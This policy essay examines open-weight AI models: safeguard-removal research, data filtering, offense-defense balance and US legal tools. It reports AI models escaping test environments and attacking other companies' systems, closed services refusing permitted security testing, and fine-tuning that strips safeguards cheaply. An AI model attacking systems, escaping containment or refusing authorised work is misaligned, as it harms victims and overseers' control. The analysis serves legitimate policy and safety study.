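The incident is good evidence that defenders need a capable model that won't refuse the work. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test one before they are attacked. Mishcon de Reya says closed services also often refuse security testing tasks, even when the tester has written permission, and that running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do such work.

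The companies also claim that defenders need models of comparable capability, but Hugging Face managed with GLM-5.2, a much weaker one. TechInformed reports that GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average in the 32-step simulated network attack that British and American government testers used for Kimi K3, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Understanding an attack log is evidently easier than carrying out the attack. But a defender who had to find unknown flaws before the attacker did might well need a stronger model.

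Giving security teams freer access to hosted models was another possible solution. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and OpenAI has since admitted it to a trusted access programme, which gives vetted security teams more freedom to use OpenAI's models for such work. If Hugging Face had belonged to the programme in July, it might not have needed GLM-5.2. But it would have been sending the evidence to OpenAI before either company knew that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face.

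David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). This is an argument for closed models to refuse fewer requests, and Washington could accept it without taking a position on open weights.

Mishcon de Reya points out that the attack came from closed models run by a leading lab, so keeping weights private had not prevented it. But OpenAI had deliberately left off the protections that its customers' requests pass through, and according to its report, those protections would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If OpenAI had published the same models, anyone could have run them without those protections. OpenAI also responded by deactivating and encrypting the research model and restricting its staff's access to it, which it could not have done to copies on other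 people's computers.

A single case cannot show how often closed services turn defenders away, or how often attackers use open models. Hugging Face also had staff who could set up a large model during an emergency. A small hospital under attack would probably have neither the hardware nor the people to do the same, so a closed service that recognised it as a victim would help it more than a model it could download for free.

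### Reading code and inspecting weights

Open-source software becomes safer when someone reads the code and finds a flaw, often down to the exact line, the maintainers publish a corrected version, and users install it. Proprietary software also becomes safer when its makers publish fixes and users install them. After OpenAI reported its models' discoveries, the makers of Artifactory published an update that credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws (Willison, 2026). Any company that installs the update is protected from those flaws, even if attackers know about them.

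Problems are harder to find in weights than in code because nobody can read weights the way they read code. Researchers can find internal patterns linked to some behaviours, but they mostly discover problems by testing the model, as they would with a closed one. Having the weights lets them test more thoroughly. The usual fix is more training, which may teach the model to refuse a question without removing the knowledge needed to answer it.

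The last step matters more, because a fix only works if the right person installs it.

| Problem | Who runs the program or model | Who is harmed | What a new version does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in an open-source program | The victim | The victim | Protects everyone who installs it |
| An open-weight model that outsiders can trick into leaking data | The victim | The victim | Protects everyone who installs it |
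| An open-weight model that helps to plan an attack | The attacker | Someone else | Nothing, because the attacker keeps the old copy |

The companies' comparison with software therefore works for flaws that endanger a model's own users, but not for misuse. If outside researchers find that an open model leaks customers' data, its developer can publish a better version and most businesses will want it. If testers find that a published model can help make a weapon, developers may use the finding to improve the next model, but attackers also learn from it which old model to keep.

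Open weights clearly help researchers who study safeguards. Outsiders could not have run most of the experiments described below on closed models. *Open Technical Problems* adds that publishing weights is not enough, because developers currently have little incentive to be open about how they manage the risks of their open models.

### How well safeguards survive further training

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safeguards last once someone can change a model's weights. The team applied nine kinds of tampering to each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions that other researchers had specially hardened. They tried 40 settings for each combination, since an attacker would not give up after one attempt. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with high scores for answers that were compliant,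 specific and convincing. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test.

No model's safeguards held. For every model, including the hardened versions, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review showing why earlier results looked better. Researchers who invent a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but when others test the defences, even the best last only several hundred steps.

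These scores measure a model's willingness to help, not its ability. A small model that answers every question about viruses may get most of the answers wrong. The danger of a release therefore depends mainly on what the model can do once its refusals are gone.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but not enough to build such a model from scratch. The altered model refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities.

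OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the rest. It also did worse than o3 at hacking. On four further biology tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Even after extra training on the subject, it fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

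Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could already do in biology. The real difference may have been even smaller, because they compared the most dangerous version of their own model with ordinary versions of its rivals, which the same training would also have made more dangerous.

The method is more informative than testing only the version a developer plans to publish, but few developers seem to have adopted it. Özcan and colleagues write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests, and that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards soon appeared. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a later exception. Its developers tested versions with the safeguards removed and found that, in the cases they tried, these gave no useful information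 on military or dual-use subjects.

OpenAI's result will also date quickly, because it applies only to one model, gpt-oss, and to the competitors of August 2025. Open models have since improved quickly. The Decoder reports that AISI puts them four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. A developer that releases a model as strong as Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore cannot rely on a test of gpt-oss.

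### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed biology documents that could be relevant to weapons. The stricter filter searched for a list of technical terms and discarded about 8% of the documents. A milder version used a small AI model to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

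The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material, using about 300 million tokens over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid those other safeguards but gave the filtered models none of the missing knowledge.

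Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test for this subject, compared with 25% for guessing at random among the four options. To make sure they were measuring knowledge, the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested whether the models could recognise the right answer without seeing the alternatives.

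The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave them the relevant document, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a document could also read it without an AI model. No defence in the study withstood the strongest combination of attacks. The 300-million-token attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which would cost about $136 at $4 per chip-hour, whereas Wallace and colleagues had assumed an attacker with millions of dollars.

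OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that removing only some of the biological text from a model's training data doesn't reduce its biological ability. The company roughly halved the amount of such text from several sources, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biological ability between gpt-oss and a similar closed model trained without that reduction.

Researchers have since tried to improve on filtering. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues used a method called GRAM to add small removable modules to a model and direct most of what it learned about virology, hacking and nuclear physics into them. A developer could publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to vetted laboratories. With filtering, the developer would have to train two separate models to do this. *Towards Architectural-Level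 Safety Control* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the developer removes the hazardous parts of the model before public release.

Roland and colleagues found that, in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had almost the same effect as filtering the data. They tested how well the removal held up using only about 500,000 tokens of the removed material, and expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the ability. Amodei cites this work, which AE Studio carried out with Anthropic, as a promising way to make open models safer. AE Studio describes the research as preliminary in its summary and says Anthropic has not applied it to its commercial models.

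In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi went a step further by training models to be bad at a subject, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They filtered out medical documents and trained on everything else as usual, but at every 50th step they also adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model had to be trained on to match a model trained on unfiltered data.

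| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2.09 million | 20 |

The ratio grows with the size of the model, which is encouraging because the models that matter are much larger. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text on which Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest model, so the extra training would be a small burden for an attacker who could obtain suitable text.

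Glarou and Jaggi's figures also make filtering look far weaker than O'Brien and colleagues found, since 100,000 tokens were enough to undo it. But the two studies measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi measure how soon a filtered model can predict medical writing as well as an unfiltered one, which it may do partly by picking up the style. O'Brien and colleagues test whether the model can answer questions. For weapons, that ability seems closer to the real danger, though neither study tests whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

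Nobody has shown that any of these methods works on a model the size of Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters as those in *Deep Ignorance*. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work, on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced unwanted knowledge more in larger models. But a very capable model might work out some of what it never read. Filtering seems better suited to biology, where specialised texts contain much of the dangerous knowledge, than to hacking, which draws heavily on ordinary programming. Moonshot did remove hacking data before publishing K3.1 Pro, so at least one large developer thinks filtering for hacking is worth trying.

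### Does wider access help attackers or defenders?

Dario Amodei's main example of wider access favouring attackers is biology. In Anthropic's statement, he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes years, even in a crash programme like the American one for Covid-19.

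The speed of the defence matters because open models follow closed ones after a delay. For hacking ability, AISI describes this delay as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models. Suppose an open model with a dangerous ability appears six months after the first closed one. If defenders can use the closed model to find a software flaw and distribute a fix within two months, they finish four months before the open model appears. If they need two years to prepare for a new virus, the open model appears 18 months before they are ready.

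The companies' case is stronger for hacking, because defenders can examine their own systems before an attacker gets in, and one update can protect millions of machines. But as Mishcon de Reya points out, an attacker needs only one weakness, while defenders have to cover them all. Many organisations are also slow to install updates, so some would remain exposed even after six months.

One reply to Amodei is that making a virus takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Özcan and colleagues propose stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would hinder attackers whichever model they used. OpenAI's 2025 test partly supports this reply, since gpt-oss answered biology questions well but fell short of experts at correcting laboratory procedures. But that was a limit of one model, and AI's practical skills have improved since.

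Mishcon de Reya replies more generally that keeping weights closed may delay attackers' access to powerful AI but won't prevent it in the long term, because knowledge spreads, thieves steal models and governments build their own. It concludes that society should prepare for attackers with powerful AI, just as cryptographers design systems on the assumption that the attacker knows the algorithm.

The comparison suits computer security, where engineers can redesign a weak system, better than it suits biology, because they cannot redesign the human body. If a vaccine takes two years to prepare, delaying a dangerous model's release by two years might save many lives, even if the model eventually became public.

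A post titled *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* criticises Amodei from the opposite direction, arguing that nearly all the defences in an earlier essay of his assume that dangerous people don't have the weights. If an equally capable open model exists, an attacker can avoid Anthropic's filters by using it instead. Even a careful closed lab that keeps its own model from adding to the danger cannot protect anyone from a model that another developer has published.

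There is little real-world evidence to settle the matter. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. The lack of such misuse suggests that the models of that time added little to the most extreme risks, though it is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Does restriction only move the risk?

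*The Open-Weight Paradox*, published in April 2026, raises a different objection to restriction. It argues that if governments restrict open models without offering well-governed alternatives, they may reduce their view of how people use AI more than they reduce the risk. People who lose legal access to one model may turn to a foreign model or an unofficial copy.

This is a good argument against a ban that offers users nothing in return. Under one, an American security team in Hugging Face's position might have to choose between closed services that refuse to help and a model it isn't allowed to run. As Amodei pointed out, attackers would be largely unaffected.

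Governments currently cannot see much of what people do with open weights, because anyone can run them on a private machine. A public release lets governments study the model, but they don't always need the weights for that. British and American testers published their assessment of K3's hacking skills while K3 was still available only as a hosted service.

The argument is also stronger against banning the use of models that are already public than against withholding a particular model. A ban leaves existing copies in circulation. If a developer finds before release that its model could help make a biological weapon and keeps the weights private, there are no public copies to use. Attackers would have to wait until another developer published an equally capable model, which in hacking has recently taken months.

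The value of that delay depends on the attacker. Mishcon de Reya points out that restricting weights hinders less capable attackers but hardly affects anyone who can train or steal a model. A foreign intelligence service would lose very little if a developer kept its weights private, but a small group without specialist knowledge could lose the only expert help available to it. OpenAI's "High" risk level for biology is meant to cover such groups.

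## How the government could restrict open models, and what it has done

Congress has passed no law specifically about open-weight models. To restrict them, officials would have to use powers that Congress created for weapons technology, hostile foreign companies and government purchasing. Nearly all of these powers work better before a developer publishes the weights than afterwards. Which powers apply also depends on where a model comes from. Export controls cover American technology going abroad, so they don't cover an American company downloading a Chinese model.

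### The rule that exempted open weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that put some AI models under export control for the first time. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes, the rule created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of certain closed models but excluded any model whose weights were public. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* connects the exclusion with the angry reaction to a California safety bill that had included open models. The governor vetoed that bill.

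The Trump administration rescinded the whole rule in May 2025, saying it had "stifled American innovation". Its AI Action Plan endorsed open models that July. But Senator Josh Hawley had already introduced a bill to ban importing AI models, including open ones, from China or exporting them there.

### Why publication usually ends export control

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that the department can put an item on a control list, or restrict particular users and uses of items that are not on it. For emerging technologies, it must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect American developers, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread. All three factors weigh against controlling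 open weights, since China already publishes models as good as the best American open ones. Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective.

Commerce's regulations also exclude published technology and software. An older set of official answers, *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, gives the example of a researcher who sends a paper to a publisher abroad. The researcher needs no licence, because the exclusion covers technology that the transaction will make public as well as technology that is already public. By the same reasoning, a developer that uploads weights for anyone to download probably needs no licence. That reasoning would not cover a developer that instead sent the file privately to one foreign customer.

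According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the exclusion partly reflects the constitutional protection of free access to information. It also makes practical sense, because a licence requirement achieves little once thousands of people have the file.

Commerce wrote this exclusion into its own regulations, so it could presumably narrow it and require developers to get a licence before publishing weights. That would restrict American developers, but Moonshot could still publish from Beijing.

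### The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it.

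The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too. The company argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, it would stop nearly all new releases of frontier models.

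Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The Harvard Law Review essay was more doubtful. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, but someone who uses a hosted model sees only its answers, not its weights or code. Commerce had also taken a different view in 2014, when, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, an official opinion held that letting people use software online is not an export if they do not download it.

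A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access to both models returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The courts may therefore never decide whether the order was lawful.

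The order has mixed implications for downloadable models. The weights are the technology itself, so giving them to a foreigner fits the legal definition of a release much better than answering a foreigner's questions does. Commerce could send a similar letter to an American developer about to publish weights, although the developer would point to the exclusion for published technology. But the June order worked within hours because Anthropic could switch off its own servers. If Fable's weights had been public, people could have kept running their own copies. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* makes the same point, arguing that export controls can at most delay the spread of abilities that already exist in many places.

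Officials ordered Fable's withdrawal because someone had found a narrow way around its safeguards. If officials applied the same standard consistently, it would also rule out every capable open-weight model, because anyone with a model's weights can train its safeguards away altogether.

The episode may have made open weights more attractive to customers. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders, and that Palantir advised customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate". They think the timing of Z.ai's release was no coincidence. Z.ai may have chosen the date and the advertising in response to the order, but it must have trained the model well before then.

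### The free-speech objection

A rule requiring permission to publish weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

The closest precedent is a case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and needed the State Department's permission to share it. The department refused permission for both the code and an academic paper describing the method. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both the paper and the source code were speech, according to an article in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication.

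The article argues that the ruling does not extend to weights. The court relied on the fact that people can read source code and use it to communicate ideas, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Another Lawfare article disagrees, arguing that courts should treat language models as "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and produce more of it. The government would then have to satisfy strict scrutiny by showing that a restriction serves a compelling purpose and goes no further than necessary.

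In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) take a position between these. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet they still regard limits on open release as a form of prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a licensing system to decide quickly and to put the burden of going to court on the censor. If weights count as speech, a testing agency that could hold a model back indefinitely without giving reasons would fail those requirements.

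The content of the rule would matter too. A judge would probably accept a delay for a model that had failed a test on biological weapons more readily than a ban on every open model above a certain size.

### What officials threatened in July

Officials had been considering other tools since 2025. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays the list that Axios published four days before the letter:

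- the Commerce Department had looked at putting Chinese AI developers on the Entity List;
- the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office had considered public warnings about Chinese models;
- an executive order would have made American companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability if something went wrong;
- Commerce had circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models.

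None of these went ahead in 2025. By July 2026, according to one of Axios' sources, officials favoured an approach that was "slower and more durable" than a ban, based on procurement rules, the threat of listings and publicity about security risks.

After the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". He also warned that "open source is not open season on American IP", which Stout reads as treating Chinese models as a trade problem. On the day of the letter, Uren (2026) concluded in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the argument inside the administration was over and that new listings seemed certain. The government had made no new listings by mid-October.

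### The Entity List

The Entity List restricts what people can send to the foreign organisations on it. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides which organisations to list. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) describes the usual terms, under which suppliers need a licence for every item covered by the export regulations and officials review applications with a presumption of refusal.

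A listing would therefore make it harder for Moonshot to buy American chips or get private technical help from American companies. Downloading a file from a listed company does not send that company anything, so ChinaTechNews overstates the effect when it describes a listing as blocking American access to a developer's technology. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has been on the list since January 2025. It has published several strong models since, and the American company Hugging Face used one of them, GLM-5.2, to investigate the attack on its systems in July 2026.

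A listing could still discourage use, because many companies' lawyers would rather avoid a blacklisted supplier than explain the difference between importing from it and exporting to it. This may be why officials value the threat of listings as well as the listings themselves.

Before the letter, an interagency panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, a post on the newsletter China Tech Bite, found that Commerce had blacklisted no Chinese model developer over distillation by mid-October. In late November Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, none of them known for developing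 models, because of the risk that they would divert advanced chips.

The Defense Department keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies", which mainly affects defence contracts. In June it added Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). American businesses can still download Qwen.

### Financial sanctions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block dealings with a foreign company, including payments, during a declared national emergency. The Treasury enforces these sanctions. If it sanctioned Moonshot, Americans could no longer pay for Moonshot's hosted service. Large hosting companies also could not sign the separate agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires of them, so sanctions could remove K3 from most big American clouds even though the weights are free.

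They would be much less effective against someone who downloads the weights and pays nothing. The Act's Berman Amendment also stops the president from using the Act to control "informational materials", and the Treasury cannot remove this exception because Congress wrote it into the statute. Lawyers would argue about whether weights qualify. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Fable and its answers arguably do, and a published file seems at least as likely to qualify as a hosted service.

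Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* objects to sanctions for a different reason. It calls the use of national security powers to enforce one company's intellectual property "a clear abuse", and says the company should instead go to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports of infringing products. But existing intellectual property law doesn't cover distillation well, and in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) a federal appeals court held that the commission's power covers material goods, not digital files sent over the internet.

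By mid-October, Washington had not followed Bessent's threat with sanctions on any Chinese model developer. Zhou described its response at that time as a mix of technical defences, procurement limits and support for American models.

### Rules on foreign technology in supply chains

Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in 2019, lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information technology that foreign adversaries could exploit. It is the most natural tool against Chinese models because it concerns technology coming into the country. Commerce could bar American companies from hosting these models or selling products that contain them.

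Commerce used this power in 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States and from updating copies that customers had already installed. The ban affected existing users too, because antivirus software quickly becomes useless without updates. A downloaded model, however, keeps working without any contact with its developer.

Commerce would also have trouble finding the copies. A company can fine-tune a Chinese model, rename it and sell it inside another product, and the buyer may not know its origin. Commerce could fairly easily enforce restrictions on a few large hosts, but it would have to rely mostly on the honesty of thousands of software companies. The order rests on the same emergency powers as sanctions, so a company could raise the exception for informational materials here too. As of Zhou's October account, Commerce had not issued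 the draft rules from 2025.

### Limits on government purchases

The government has much more freedom over its own purchases. On 1 October 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would ban federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern". Agencies would have to remove any they already use, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. According to Zhou, the bill would also cover other companies' software that relies on a restricted model.

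The Senate's proposed defence authorisation act for 2027 contains a similar ban for the Defense Department. Section 1651 names ten developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba. It also covers "derivative models", meaning models substantially derived from a restricted one by fine-tuning, merging or distillation.

That definition could affect American developers. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of its early training data, and someone would have to decide whether this makes its models "substantially" Chinese. Inspecting the weights wouldn't settle the question, so the Defense Department would have to rely on the developer's own records.

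Purchasing rules can also change what private companies do. Suppose a software company earns $1 million a year from federal contracts and saves $300,000 a year by using a Chinese model. If it cannot afford to maintain two versions of its product, it will drop the Chinese model for all its customers. A company with no federal customers would be unaffected. Both measures were still proposals in mid-October.

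### Making companies disclose Chinese models

In April 2026 two House committees began asking American companies about their use of Chinese models, starting with Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees continued after the letter, as the House Homeland Security Committee announced in *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), and later questioned the delivery company DoorDash. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

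The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China published their findings on 20 November. They concluded that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track. They titled one group of recommendations "Know What Is Running".

The committees compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually set aside $5 billion to remove and replace. The comparison fairly describes how cheap technology spreads before officials act. It is less convincing on cost, because a company can replace a model without sending workers to cell towers, although the committees point out that the work can still take months. They are probably right that a renamed model is harder to trace than a piece of equipment.

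Disclosure would let customers and agencies decide whether to accept a model, but it would not stop anyone from using one. It depends on companies knowing which models their suppliers use, and criminals would ignore it. An American disclosure law would have made no difference, for example, to the break-ins the committees describe at several large South Korean banks in the autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

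A general duty to disclose would need new legislation. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that forcing AI companies to publish information may conflict with the First Amendment, and they point to California as an early test case. Alternatively, the government could publish the information itself. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

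### The November rule on remote access to chips

The most important restriction since the letter is a chip rule that Commerce issued on 16 November. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round export controls by renting American chips in other countries. Tang reported that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba now have to identify their end users. Suppliers also face extra licence requirements when they sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the measure as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before it has finished taking comments.

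The rule could weaken or delay the next Chinese models by limiting the computing power available to train them, but it doesn't restrict any model that people can already download. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are a better chokepoint than weights because nobody can copy a chip by downloading it.

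Trump's comments that day help explain why the administration was slower to act against Chinese developers themselves. Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of being late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said "we're having a very good relationship with China right now". He was leaving that day for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

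### Testing before release

A government that tested open models before release could act before their weights became public. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review of frontier models' hacking abilities and, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, disclaimed any intention to license models. The framework that followed in August apparently excludes all open-weight models, American as well as Chinese, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

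MacCarthy thinks this makes no sense. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy asks why that should excuse the new version from the same tests. Security researchers also reported that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, though without breaking into anyone else's systems.

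Testing an open model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss, measures what an attacker would have. It also answers the common objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies to that objection that people can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too. This reply is weaker because the developer of a closed model still has its filters and can close accounts.

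MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail the tests, and argues that Washington could enforce a ban through Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. This would work best for the biggest models, such as K3, which few people could run without a host. A model that fits on a laptop could circulate privately for years. Washington could not enforce the ban on foreign hosts, whatever the model's size, so MacCarthy also wants an agreement with China and would require American testing of any model sold in the United States.

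Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that China already requires a security assessment before developers offer a model to the public, and that more than 700 models had gone through it by the end of 2025. This evidently hasn't stopped Chinese developers from publishing weights. But the Chinese system also enforces political censorship, so it offers little evidence of how long a serious test for hacking or biological risks would take.

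Members of Congress have proposed giving the government stronger powers over AI models. A House bill of 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, would let the government restrict or shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). This is straightforward for a hosted model, but nobody can shut down every copy of a published one. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models, create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A power to block releases would work better for restricting open models, provided officials used it before the models were published.

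Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called in June for binding tests like those for new medicines, with government power to block unsafe releases. In November, he proposed legislation for frontier labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Testing and the power to block training matter most for developers of open models, because evaluators inside a lab can do nothing about copies that have already been released.

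Trump has given mixed signals about such laws. According to Reuters, he told reporters in early November "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. About two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

### Could small developers comply?

Much of the cost of testing is the same for every developer. If a full set of tests cost $2 million, it would add about 9% to the roughly $23 million of computing that a model like Mistral's Large 4 needs, but only 0.04% to the cost of a model that takes $5 billion to train. A university group or a volunteer project might not be able to afford the tests at all.

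The number of modified models is another difficulty. People have built more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen alone, and testing them all at a rate of one every two days would take over 500 years. A workable law would have to put the main duty on the original developer and base that duty on what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning. It could then exempt most modified versions, but not any trained specifically for dangerous work.

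Amodei would exempt less capable models, which would spare most small developers. Just Security's article on export controls proposes something similar, in which the rules for releasing a model would depend on its risk. Most models would stay open to everyone, but only vetted researchers would get those that could help design biological weapons. A small company with a very capable model would still need help, and the government could pay for its tests, much as American and British officials tested K3's hacking skills themselves.

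Developers may also worry about lawsuits over what others do with their weights. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbor, or legal protection, for those who publish open weights. If Congress required models to pass the tests to qualify, small developers would get something in return for the cost of testing.

The objection is a good reason to set a high threshold and share the expense of testing, but it only weakly supports exempting every open model, since Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also publish weights and can easily afford the tests.

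### Did the letter change anything?

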